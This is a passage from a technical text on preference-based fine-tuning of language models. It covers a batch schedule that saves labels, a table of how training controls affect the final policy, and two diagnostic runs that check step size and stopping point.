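In the earlier example with R = 10 and a target error of 0.01, equal batches needed about 7 million pairs in total, ignoring constants. If all batches but the last instead start at 22,026 pairs and halve each round, they total less than 45,000. The final batch needs about a million pairs, so this schedule uses roughly 85% fewer labels. The target policy stays the same because preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reference policy is fixed.

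### Speed or destination

For most of these controls, the effect on the final policy depends on whether the loss has a finite optimum.

| Control | Finite optimum | No finite optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller steps, below the stability limit | Slower progress and smaller fluctuations | A smaller margin when the run ends |
| Steps above the limit | Possible cycles | Larger margins, and possibly a different direction |
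| Decaying schedule | Smaller fluctuations at the end | A final margin that depends on the total step length |
| More pairs per gradient step | Smaller fluctuations | Little change at the same total step length |
| More labels per pair | An optimum closer to the target | Possibly a finite optimum |
| Better likelihood estimates | Less bias in the optimum | Less bias in each pair's weight |
| Selecting prompts | A different optimum, unless the policy can fit all true preferences | Different pairs whose margins grow |
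| Kim and colleagues' batch schedule | Fewer labels for the same precision | Outside the theorem |

A developer can use two extra runs to check whether the original step size or the stopping point affected the final model. The first run halves the learning rate and doubles the number of steps, which keeps the total step length the same. If the final model changes, noise or instability at the original step size was affecting the result. The second run keeps the original learning rate and doubles the number of steps, with the schedule stretched to match. If the margins keep growing while the loss hardly changes, the original run stopped because its schedule ended, not because the model had converged.
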